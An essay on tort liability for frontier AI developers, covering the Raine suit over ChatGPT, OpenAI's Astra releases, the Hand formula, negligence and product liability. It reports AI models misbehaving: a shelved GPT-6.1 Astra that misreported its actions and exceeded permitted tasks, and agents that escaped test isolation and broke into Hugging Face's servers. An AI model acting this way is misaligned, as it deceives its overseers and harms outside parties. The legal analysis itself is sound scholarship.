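Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that Altman learned in spring 2024 that Google would present its new Gemini model on 14 May, and moved the launch of GPT-4o forward to 13 May. It says that OpenAI then compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming, the deliberate search for ways a model could cause harm. It also quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that the company planned the launch party before knowing whether the launch was safe. The parents base some of these allegations on press reports, and have not yet had to prove them at trial.

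The *First Amended Complaint* also criticizes the kind of tests OpenAI ran. The parents infer from the later system card for GPT-5 that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o mainly on single prompts, each asking one harmful question. GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions in these tests, but its score fell to 73.5% when OpenAI tested it in conversations with several exchanges. If the parents are right, the length of testing was only part of the problem, because several more weeks of single-prompt tests might have produced the same perfect score.

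The 73.5% figure became public in August 2025, more than a year after the launch, so it does not show what OpenAI knew in May 2024. The parents' better argument is that long conversations were an ordinary use of ChatGPT and that a test resembling them was reasonably available. On the day they sued, OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The date OpenAI learned this is important because from then on it was also deciding whether to keep the model available unchanged.

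In November 2025, OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam's death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that he had found information about suicide elsewhere. It also argued that he had broken its terms of use. These arguments mainly concern what caused his death, so OpenAI could win on them without showing that its testing was adequate.

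*Raine* is still pending, now as part of a larger proceeding. It was among the cases in a November 2025 motion to have one court handle them together, according to the Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the San Francisco Superior Court ordered the coordination of twelve cases in February 2026. The plaintiffs allege, among other things, that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without adequate safety testing. The group behind four new suits expected them to join the proceeding in October, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The eight states that sued OpenAI that month also accuse it of moving from one release to the next without enough testing.

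### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decisions in August and September 2026 are a more recent example of what a developer knew before it acted. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach "Critical", the highest risk level in its framework. It paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it classified Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. The wider rollout began two days later, with a public version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

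OpenAI restricted its own work before it was sure of the danger, which is a point in its favour. But when it released Astra, it knew the model could do serious damage, so it most needed to know how often the model's refusals would fail against a skilled and persistent attacker. A court reviewing the release would look for those test results first. It would also ask whether anyone had weighed the likely failures against the benefit of giving the public the model's other capabilities.

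On 28 September, however, a day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in some tests the model had not accurately disclosed its actions, and that it tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* called the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model for safety reasons.

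GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI cancelled, was better than the company's earlier models at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, a summary of the *Wall Street Journal*'s original report. It was also less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up at an obstacle. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within limits. Training a model to keep going could plausibly also make it more likely to go on without permission.

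The comparison with GPT-6 Astra was useful even though nobody could state either model's absolute risk. If a new model does worse than its predecessor on the same test, the developer has a reason to hold it back without estimating how many accidents it would cause. This reasoning works only if the test can still distinguish the two models and the predecessor was itself acceptable.

The press accounts date the announcement but not the tests, so they do not show how quickly OpenAI acted on what it found. Shelving the release also leaves open whether OpenAI will use the model internally. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports Jain as saying that OpenAI wants its models to be safe both internally and after release, but has "an extremely high bar" for those it ships to users. That may mean a lower bar for internal use, so OpenAI would need separate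 evidence before relying on GPT-6.1 Astra for its own research.

### When ignorance creates a duty to find out

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can estimate the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot, usually because too few similar events have happened. An insurer faces risk because it can estimate the chance of a house fire from thousands of earlier ones. The invented release involves risk only because its facts fix the chance of harm at 1.0% or 0.6%. A real board would face something closer to uncertainty. One adviser might put the chance of a $20 billion harm at 0.1% and another at 5%, and the board would have no past cases to show who was right. At 0.1%, the expected loss is $20 million, so $40 million of further tests would cost too much even if they removed the danger entirely. At 5%, the expected loss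 is $1 billion, and the same tests might be well worth the money.

Averaging the two estimates would hide the advisers' disagreement, which is material information. The directors should know why the advisers differ and whether any affordable test would bring them closer together. No court has decided when an AI developer's ignorance obliges it to investigate, wait or release in stages, but the definition of an informed decision in *Van Gorkom* offers some guidance.

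The case for a duty to investigate is strongest when a suitable test exists, its cost is small compared with the possible harm, and the result could change the release decision. Testing reduces risk only if the developer would fix, restrict or withhold the model after a bad result. Evidence that the developer would have released the model whatever the tests found would hurt its case in court. The law can also discourage investigation, because a developer that looks for dangers creates documents that plaintiffs may later use against it.

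Waiting makes sense when a developer expects to learn more soon, for example from a suitable test due within months, or needs time to repair a weakness it has already found. The case for waiting is strongest when the developer plans to publish the model's weights, because it could not undo a mistake. But while it waits, users go without a useful tool, defenders take longer to find weaknesses in their own systems, and a less careful rival may release a similar model. A developer can't be obliged to wait just because it doesn't know everything its model can do. That is true of every frontier model, so none could ever be released.

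A staged release suits dangers that only real use will reveal, if the developer can notice them early and withdraw access before they become severe. It is a poor way to learn about a harm so large that one instance would be unacceptable. In that case the developer needs to withhold the dangerous ability, as OpenAI did for most users of GPT-6 Astra, and check that the restriction holds before widening access.

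The invented developer could have combined these approaches. After two weeks of tests, it could have admitted a small group of vetted customers, blocked advanced cyber requests, and spent the other four weeks finishing the evaluations. It would have earned some revenue and still been able to stop. The customer who attacked the hospitals might still have been admitted, or found a way around the block. But the company could have shown a court what it knew at each stage and why it thought that was enough to proceed.

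## Reasonable care and how courts measure it

A hospital that sues the invented developer has to show negligence, which means that the company failed to take reasonable care and so caused harm that the law compensates. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, jurors decide how "a reasonably careful person" would have acted in the defendant's situation. The hospital does not have to show that anyone acted in bad faith or that the board was badly informed. An honest and well-briefed chief executive can still fail the test if a reasonably careful one would have waited.

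### Duty, breach, causation and harm

A negligence claim has four elements, and the plaintiff loses if any one of them is missing.

The judge decides whether the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) says that companies generally owe one to everyone whom their activities foreseeably put at risk of injury or property damage. The duty doesn't depend on a contract, so the developer owes it even to a hospital that has never used its models. But judges sometimes rule that no duty exists in a whole class of cases because they think liability would do more harm than good. Courts have held, for example, that car dealers don't have to check whether their customers have driving licences. A developer might argue that selling access to a general-purpose model is just as ordinary, but the comparison is weak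 if the developer itself thought the model needed six weeks of tests for dangerous capabilities.

A defendant breaches the duty by failing to take reasonable care. The jury normally decides whether a breach occurred, but a judge can end the case early if no reasonable jury could find one.

Next, the plaintiff must show that the breach caused the harm, usually by proving that the harm would probably not have happened without it. This would be hard in the invented case. The missing four weeks of tests would have cut the chance of the harm from 1.0% to 0.6%, preventing about four in ten such disasters, which falls short of the "more likely than not" standard. The hospitals would need evidence about this particular attack, for instance that the missing tests covered the same kind of intrusion and that the company would have blocked it after a bad result. They could argue instead that the company's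 mistake was to launch when it did. But if the company had finished the tests, found nothing and launched four weeks later, the customer could have carried out the same attack then.

The last element is harm that negligence law compensates. Patients' injuries clearly qualify. A hospital's lost income is more doubtful, because courts usually refuse compensation for purely financial loss, and the parties could dispute whether a disabled network counts as property damage. The company might therefore not owe the full $20 billion even if it lost on every other element.

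The developer would argue that the customer who attacked the hospitals was solely responsible because he committed a crime. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts now tend to accept this defense only if the misuse was unforeseeable. Developers publish warnings about cyberattacks and test whether their models can carry them out, so they would struggle to call one unforeseeable. However, some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable crimes, partly because they thought such liability would be bad policy. States have disagreed about guns and may also disagree about AI, so the same claim could succeed in one state and fail in another.

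### When the route is a surprise

Developers can often predict a type of harm without predicting how it will happen. Courts generally require only that the defendant could have foreseen harm of the same general kind. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a British case from 1963, workers left paraffin lamps around an unattended open manhole. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that nobody could have expected. The House of Lords still allowed his claim, because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could reach them.

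By the same reasoning, a developer that knows its model can break into computer networks doesn't need to have predicted which network a customer would attack or which software flaw he would use. It is harder to decide how broadly to describe the harm. "A cyberattack on a hospital" is specific enough to help a developer choose precautions, but "some serious misuse" is so broad that almost any harm would be foreseeable, since a general-purpose model has so many uses. Van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability a "nebulous and pliable concept" and note that courts sometimes label an injury unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair.

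A developer's own safety framework limits its ability to argue that a harm was unforeseeable. If the framework lists cyberattacks among the dangers to test for, the company foresaw them. A danger left off the list can still be foreseeable, because a careful developer would have known about it if other researchers had published evidence of it.

### The Hand formula

Judges have long tried to define more precisely how much care is enough. The best-known attempt comes from a case about the *Anna C*, a barge carrying flour in New York Harbor in January 1944. According to Casebriefs' *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, a tug tried to move vessels at the pier, and the barge came loose, drifted away and sank. The employee who should have been watching it had gone ashore. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, reasoned that whether the owner should have kept someone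 aboard depended on the probability that the barge would break loose, the size of the resulting loss and the burden of preventing it.

In its modern form, the Hand formula requires a precaution if

*B* < Δ*P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, Δ*P* is the amount by which it reduces the probability of harm, and *L* is the loss if the harm happens. Using the reduction in probability, and not the whole probability, is important because few precautions remove a danger completely.

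In the hypothetical release, the four weeks of tests the company skipped would have reduced the probability of a $20 billion loss by 0.4 percentage points, an expected saving of $80 million. The tests would have cost $40 million, so the company was negligent to omit them.

But suppose that waiting four weeks would also have cost users $50 million, because they would have gone without a useful tool. *B* is then $90 million, which is more than $80 million, so omitting the tests becomes reasonable even though the danger to the hospitals is the same.

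American courts have good authority for counting the users' loss. Ramakrishnan quotes the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, which weighs a risk against the "social utility" of the defendant's conduct. But a developer could easily inflate the figure. A four-week delay postpones most of the model's benefits rather than destroying them, and some users would use a rival's model or the developer's previous one in the meantime. The developer also couldn't count the same loss twice, once as its own lost sales and again as its customers' inconvenience. And if the court counts benefits to everyone, it should count every harm the tests might have prevented, including small frauds and break-ins that the $20 billion excludes.

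The result also depends heavily on the estimated reduction in probability. If only the company's own costs count, the tests break even at a reduction of 0.2 percentage points, since 0.2% of $20 billion is $40 million. If the users' $50 million also counts, they break even at 0.45 percentage points. Real experts' estimates might range from 0.05 to 1 percentage point.

| Reduction in probability (percentage points) | Expected saving | If the burden is $40 million | If the burden is $90 million |
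|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $10 million | Reasonable to omit | Reasonable to omit |
| 0.2 | $40 million | Break-even | Reasonable to omit |
| 0.4 | $80 million | Negligent to omit | Reasonable to omit |
| 0.45 | $90 million | Negligent to omit | Break-even |
| 1 | $200 million | Negligent to omit | Negligent to omit |

With estimates this far apart, the outcome depends on which expert the jury believes rather than on the formula. Averaging the estimates doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on the type of average and negligence law does not tell jurors which to use. The ordinary average of 0.05 and 1 is 0.525, which makes the company negligent even with the higher burden. The geometric mean, which statisticians often prefer for estimates that differ by large multiples, is about 0.22, which makes the company negligent only if the users' loss is ignored.

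Jurors rarely see the formula. They hear evidence about the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of further precautions, and then decide what a careful company would have done. The formula still helps lawyers see which facts matter. In this case, the hospitals should focus on proving what the missing tests would have found, and the developer on proving how burdensome the delay would have been.

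### Custom, expertise and voluntary standards

Jurors who can't estimate the probabilities themselves can look at what other companies do. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts generally treat failure to follow an industry's safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence. If every other frontier developer completed its planned evaluations before launch, the hypothetical developer would have to explain why it did not.

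Courts give more weight to evidence that a defendant broke industry custom than to evidence that the defendant followed it. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) traces this principle to the 1932 tugboat case *The T.J. Hooper*. A storm sank coal barges that tugs were towing along the Atlantic coast. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed weather reports that would have sent them into harbour. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but Judge Hand, who wrote the *Carroll Towing* opinion 15 years later, still held the tugs' owner responsible. He reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device, and that courts have the final say on what care requires.

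#### Custom among competitors

Custom deserves some weight because it usually reflects many people's experience of what works. Custom in frontier AI rests on much less experience. So few companies train the most capable models that a practice can become customary because three or four executives chose it. These companies also compete to launch first. If all of them cut testing from six weeks to two, each could point to the others to show that two weeks was normal.

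*The T.J. Hooper* lets a court reject the defense that a developer followed industry custom, but the case is harder to apply to AI. Radios were cheap and already familiar, and anybody could see how a weather report would help a tug. Before requiring a new kind of AI evaluation, a court would need evidence that the test works, and most of the people qualified to give that evidence work for the companies whose custom is in dispute. A plaintiff's best evidence may therefore be that one developer has already used the precaution successfully. A single company's practice isn't a custom, but it shows that the precaution is possible and roughly what it costs.

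The hypothetical developer's own framework may be the strongest evidence against it. Courts generally let a plaintiff use a company's internal rules as evidence of what the company considered careful, but they don't treat every breach as negligence. This limit makes sense because otherwise companies that promised little would be safer in court than those that promised a lot. The developer could try to show that its six-week target was cautious and that two weeks was still reasonable. It would need to explain what it had learned since writing the framework that made the other four weeks unnecessary.

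#### What an expert should know

Negligence law also requires a company with special expertise to use it, so a frontier developer can't excuse itself by saying that an ordinary software company would have missed the danger. The developer should know the published research on its type of model as well as its own test results.

Ramakrishnan notes that Chinmayi Sharma and Bryan Choi have each suggested going further and treating AI developers as professionals, under a standard modelled on medical malpractice. This could raise expectations of individual engineers. But courts in malpractice cases traditionally give great weight to what other doctors normally do, and medicine has a huge number of practitioners, independent research and long experience of treating patients. Giving the same weight to the normal practices of a few AI companies would let them largely set their own legal standard.

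Voluntary standards written by a wider group, including independent researchers, would be better evidence of reasonable care. But a standard is useful only to the extent that its tests address the danger in the case. A developer that followed a standard for testing biological risks could not use it to defend poor testing for cyberattacks.

### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

In a 2026 article, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main form of tort liability for frontier developers, while many legal scholars think it suits AI badly and would replace it with rules that depend less on fault. However, he wants courts to change negligence in two ways.

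He argues in part that the general duty of care applies whether a developer causes harm by releasing a model, publishing its weights, letting a thief steal them, giving a dangerous model to an untrustworthy customer, or using a model internally. More specialised rules often depend on a sale or a defect, so they don't cover all of these cases.

Ramakrishnan's more distinctive argument is that negligence can take account of benefits to outsiders. A company usually collects only part of the value its product creates. If a model teaches a student to write software, the student's future employers and customers also benefit, but few of them pay the developer. A developer that had to pay for every harm its model contributed to, while collecting only some of the benefits, would have reason to make the model less useful than it should be. Ramakrishnan imagines a model answering questions about safe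 doses of a common medicine. If the developer were liable whenever a user misused the answer, it would probably train the model to refuse too often. Under negligence, it would be liable only if giving the information was unjustified.

The same reasoning applies to a student who learns programming from a model and then uses that skill to steal from a crypto wallet. Ramakrishnan finds it implausible that the developer should pay merely because its model was effective at teaching programming. But he calls it "doctrinally and normatively indefensible" to exempt developers from all liability for misuse. Judges can protect useful services through no-duty rulings and early dismissals, while letting stronger claims go to a jury.

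Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence works better when a disaster would bankrupt the company. The hypothetical developer is worth $5 billion, so it cannot lose more than that. If it skips the tests and is sure to lose in court after a disaster, a 1.0% chance of disaster gives it an expected loss of $50 million. If it spends $40 million on the tests and a jury would then excuse it, it comes out $10 million ahead. If it had to pay regardless of care, the tests would reduce its expected loss by only $20 million, half of what they cost. The advantage of negligence would disappear if a jury were more than one-third likely to blame the company even after full testing, because the tests would no longer save it money.

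#### A wider duty of care

Ramakrishnan's first proposed change concerns financial and emotional harm. Suppose a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer. A human salesperson who lied would be liable for fraud, but the model isn't a legal person and nobody at the company intended the lie. Ordinary negligence law probably wouldn't help either, because it protects people from purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. A child whom a chatbot had drawn into sexualised conversations could also be left without a remedy if the harm was emotional.

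Ramakrishnan would close this gap by giving developers a duty to take care not to release models that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. The customer would still have to show that the developer was careless. He also suggests an alternative based on clear expectations of safety, which would cover some behaviour that isn't criminal. The duty would expand only for a limited set of serious wrongs, so developers would not be liable for every piece of bad financial advice.

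#### The malfunction rule

His second proposal helps plaintiffs who can't easily find out what went wrong inside the company. Showing that the model behaved in a clearly flawed way, for example by encouraging a child to commit suicide, would alone be enough to get the case to a jury. The jury could then find the developer negligent without expert testimony or internal documents. The developer could still argue that it had taken reasonable care, and in a stronger version of the proposal it would have to prove this.

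The idea resembles the old doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a pedestrian, a jury can infer that somebody inside was careless. Ramakrishnan thinks a model that behaves like a serious wrongdoer supports the same inference, because the developer either failed to look for the tendency or knew about it and released the model anyway. He offers several definitions of a malfunction, including behaviour that would be a crime or intentional wrong if a human did it, behaviour that violates society's clear expectations of safety, and behaviour that contradicts the developer's specific intentions for the model.

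The inference is strongest when a model does something terrible in an ordinary conversation. It is weaker when a skilled attacker has spent weeks trying to get around the safeguards, because even a careful developer can't yet block every such attempt. It would also be weaker if the invented customer had told the model that he was a security consultant with permission to test the hospitals' systems, since a human expert deceived in this way might have committed no crime. The hospitals would have a much stronger case for applying the malfunction rule if the customer had said he wanted to shut down hospitals and the model had helped him anyway.

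### Objections to relying on negligence

In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that plaintiffs will struggle to prove what reasonable care requires when developers themselves cannot verify that a model will behave as intended. In a separate 2026 paper that Ramakrishnan discusses, Weil adds that negligence law focuses on precautions the defendant failed to take. If a model causes harm through behaviour that nobody knows how to predict or prevent, there may be no such precaution for the plaintiff to identify.

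Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be the careless act. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company can breach its duty of care by selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. The same reasoning can apply to the invented release. Even with full testing, it carries a 0.6% chance of a $20 billion loss, an expected harm of $120 million. If its total benefits were worth less than that, a careful developer would not release it. Ramakrishnan also reports finding no case in which a developer defended itself by saying that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers all claimed to have taken reasonable precautions.

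This answers Weil's legal point better than his practical one. Courts can find a whole release unreasonable, but a judge may hesitate to rule that a company should not have sold a product millions of people use. The *Restatement (Third)* says that courts may consider a no-duty rule when a plaintiff claims that manufacturing a product is negligent in itself. Plaintiffs will probably do better if they can identify a smaller step the company should have taken, such as restricting one ability or waiting for one test.

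Other critics doubt that juries can judge frontier AI. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, objects that negligence may force judges and jurors to interpret cutting-edge research. Fathom, an AI governance organisation, points out that a jury might have to assess a company's choice of evaluations ten years later, when the field has changed too much for the verdict to be much help to developers deciding what to do next. Jurors already decide difficult cases about drugs and medical treatment, so complexity alone is not a decisive objection. Delay is a more serious problem for AI, because a developer may release several generations of models before a court rules on the first.

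The malfunction rule would make the jury's task easier in some cases, but plaintiffs might investigate less if they could reach a jury by showing only what the model did. Plaintiffs who must prove carelessness have to investigate companies' decisions, and what they find can warn the public and embarrass the company into changing. Ramakrishnan takes this objection seriously but thinks it would be unfair to make injured people pay for investigations mainly to benefit everybody else. He also expects them to keep looking for evidence of misconduct because it can increase their damages. The early suits against OpenAI support this prediction, since many plaintiffs alleged specific failures in its safety testing.

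### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Negligence law applies to internal deployment because the duty of care covers risky activities whether or not a company sells anything. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the clearest example so far. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company was testing several models' cybersecurity skills with reduced safeguards. The models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports METR's finding that the attack lasted six days and involved roughly 700 agents. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

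#### What OpenAI could foresee

OpenAI could have predicted that models trained and tested for hacking might leave a test environment and enter other people's systems, even though it probably could not have predicted that its agents would choose Hugging Face. In May 2024, Van der Merwe and colleagues had described a similar case as an example of when a developer might be liable for careless development. In their example, a model under evaluation produced a computer worm that escaped and damaged machines around the world.

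OpenAI also had more specific warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing the company's technical report, says that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by agents on 27 June. The on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. About a month before the alert, an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission and communicate through an unauthorised channel. OpenAI wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

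People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how obvious it was beforehand, and a large research company must receive many alerts that turn out to be harmless. The jury would have to judge the decision of 27 June on what OpenAI knew that day. But its staff had already seen agents break the rule against internet access, the same kind of failure that later allowed the attack. A court would normally treat what employees learned in the course of their work as the company's knowledge, even if the internal team had never told the on-call staff.

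#### Which precautions existed

In July, Weil thought negligence would be hard to prove. OpenAI had written rules forbidding this kind of conduct, trained its models to follow them, and run the tests in an isolated environment with tightly limited network access. He also thought it was unclear whether reducing the safeguards was unreasonable, because testing a less restricted model can be informative. If a model refuses every hacking task, for example, its developer learns little about how well it can hack.

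Given the details that OpenAI published in August, Hugging Face's position looks much stronger than that of the hospitals in the invented case. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. OpenAI already had a relevant precaution and knew how to run it. If the company could have used these safeguards to alert staff without blocking the models' work, it could have kept most of the evaluation's value. Pausing the tests after the June alert would also have been a fairly small burden. Under the Hand formula, a modest reduction in the chance of a serious intrusion could justify either step.

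*When AI Becomes the Hacker*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, argues that deliberately disabling safety classifiers in a poorly contained environment begins to look like a failure to take reasonable care. The more a developer weakens one safeguard for a test, the more it should rely on the others. OpenAI's slow response is further evidence of weak monitoring. Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* says that roughly ten days reportedly passed between the agents' escape and OpenAI's discovery that its own tests were responsible. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to the FBI by the time OpenAI contacted it on 20 July.

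OpenAI has since planned stronger network protections, more monitoring and more centralised incident response. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use later improvements to prove earlier carelessness, because companies might otherwise avoid making them. So Hugging Face would have to rely mainly on what OpenAI knew and could have done before the attack.

#### Causation and harm

Hugging Face would also need to show that an earlier response would probably have prevented the intrusion. Stopping the evaluation in June would have helped only if OpenAI had then fixed the weakness or kept similar tests from running in July. Better monitoring during the attack might not have prevented the first break-in, but it could have shortened the attack and reduced the damage.

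The type of harm may be a bigger obstacle. Hugging Face reported that limited internal data and credentials had been accessed, and its main loss may have been the cost of investigating and repairing its systems, which a court could treat as purely financial. Ramakrishnan's wider duty would help Hugging Face because a person who broke into the same systems would have committed a crime. His malfunction rule would help for the same reason, and it would let Hugging Face reach a jury without first proving which of OpenAI's precautions had been inadequate.

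No court has applied negligence law to the incident. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California on 29 September, but it relied on the state's computer crime law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The plaintiffs also cite a California statute, in force since January 2026, that bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI could not use that defense in a negligence case, but it could still argue that it had taken reasonable care to contain the agents.

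Other developers will find it harder to claim that such an incident surprised them. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also broken into real systems during testing. A company that now runs a similar evaluation knows that agents can escape, that they may attack outsiders, and that early signs of this deserve an immediate response.

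## Liability that does not depend on how the decision was made

A hospital suing a developer would not need to argue about the developer's care if the law made the developer pay regardless. American courts could reach that result in two ways. They could class frontier development as an abnormally dangerous activity and hold the developer liable however carefully it had made its decision. Or they could treat the model as a product and ask whether it was defective. Product liability focuses on the product rather than the company's conduct, but in practice the parties still argue a lot about reasonableness.

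### Abnormally dangerous activities

People who blast rock with dynamite or keep tigers must pay for the injuries they cause, even if they took every sensible precaution. The judge, not the jury, decides whether an activity belongs in this class. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* lists six factors for the judge to weigh:

- whether the activity carries a high degree of risk to people or property
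- whether the resulting harm is likely to be great
- whether reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk
- whether the activity is uncommon
- whether it is unsuited to the place where it happens
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community

Under the shorter test in the *Restatement (Third)*, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common usage and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. The activity's value to the community is no longer a separate factor.

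The hypothetical release clearly meets the factor on the size of the harm. A 1.0% chance less clearly counts as a high degree of risk, though a court can treat a small chance of an enormous loss as highly significant. The location factor matters little for software that anyone can reach over the internet.

The factor on reasonable care gives the hospitals an awkward choice. Even full testing would have left a 0.6% chance of disaster, which suggests care cannot make the release safe. But in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability to a company that shipped a toxic chemical through a Chicago suburb. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that careful handling could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was adequate. The more convincingly the hospitals show that four more weeks of tests would have stopped the attack, the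 more their case resembles *American Cyanamid*.

Whether an activity is in common usage depends on how the judge describes it. Only a few companies train frontier models, but a huge number of people use them. Comments in the *Restatement (Third)* treat transmitting electricity as common, although few companies do it, because the wires run everywhere. A developer would argue that widespread use of its models makes its activity common too.

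The hospitals' case is also harder because a customer carried out the attack. Courts have refused to call making or selling guns abnormally dangerous, largely because the danger comes from what buyers do with them. The doctrine fits the intrusion into Hugging Face better, since OpenAI itself was running the agents when they escaped, which looks more like a tiger escaping from its owner.

Weil thinks judges could apply the doctrine to frontier AI without much legal innovation if they shared his view of the risks. But in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, he predicts that they probably won't, because treating one part of software development like blasting will seem strange to them. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, also considers strict liability unlikely under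 current law, at least if courts see AI as socially useful.

### When a model is a defective product

A product can be defective in its manufacture, its design or its warnings. Liability for manufacturing defects comes closest to pure strict liability. If a bottle leaves the factory cracked, the maker is liable however good its quality control was. Weil says the AI equivalent would be something like shipping a copy of a model with the wrong weights, which isn't what people worry about. Most claims about AI will therefore concern design or warnings.

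#### Two tests for design

Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court reserved the test for cases that jurors can judge from everyday experience. The test suits a case in which a chatbot encouraged a child to commit suicide, since jurors don't need an expert to tell them that people expect a chatbot not to do that. It is much less helpful when a skilled attacker has defeated a model's safeguards, because ordinary users have no settled idea of how well a model should resist.

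Under the risk-utility test, a design is typically defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk without raising the price or reducing performance too much. Weil calls this "pretty negligence like in practice". A jury has to weigh safety against price and performance, much as it would under the Hand formula. If no known design would have prevented the injury, the plaintiff usually loses.

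A design claim still differs from a negligence claim because the hospitals must show a flaw in the released model itself, not just that tests were missing. They would have to identify a safeguard that the tests would have led the company to add, such as a block on advanced cyber requests. A developer could therefore lose after completing all six weeks of testing if its model lacked a feasible safeguard, or win after testing nothing if its model was as safe as any practical alternative. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove who decided what, which can make the case easier to bring.

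#### Warnings

The developer's knowledge matters again in failure-to-warn claims, because plaintiffs generally must show that the developer knew or should have known of the danger. These claims could work well for users. According to an article on Mondaq, plaintiffs can be expected to argue that companies should have warned about emotional dependency, reinforced delusions and risks to children. Warnings do much less to protect outsiders, because a criminal will ignore them and a hospital that has never used the model won't see them.

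#### Whether a model is a product at all

Courts have traditionally classed software as a service rather than a product. Product liability also normally requires a commercial seller, so Weil thinks it would not cover free models or a model tailored to a single customer. It would be hard to apply to internal deployment, where the company hasn't sold anything. Hugging Face would have trouble using product liability against OpenAI, even though a bystander can often sue over a defective product that somebody else bought.

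### The early cases

The most important American ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had talked at length with a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the claims proceed, including wrongful death, but dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress (Bloomberg Law, *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide*, 2025).

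Conway held that the Character.AI app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The alleged defects included having no age checks and no way to report problems, according to a Moody's analysis for insurers. Google had allegedly built the underlying language model and supplied computing services. Conway let the claim proceed that this made Google liable as a component maker. A frontier developer could face the same claim over an app that another company builds on its model.

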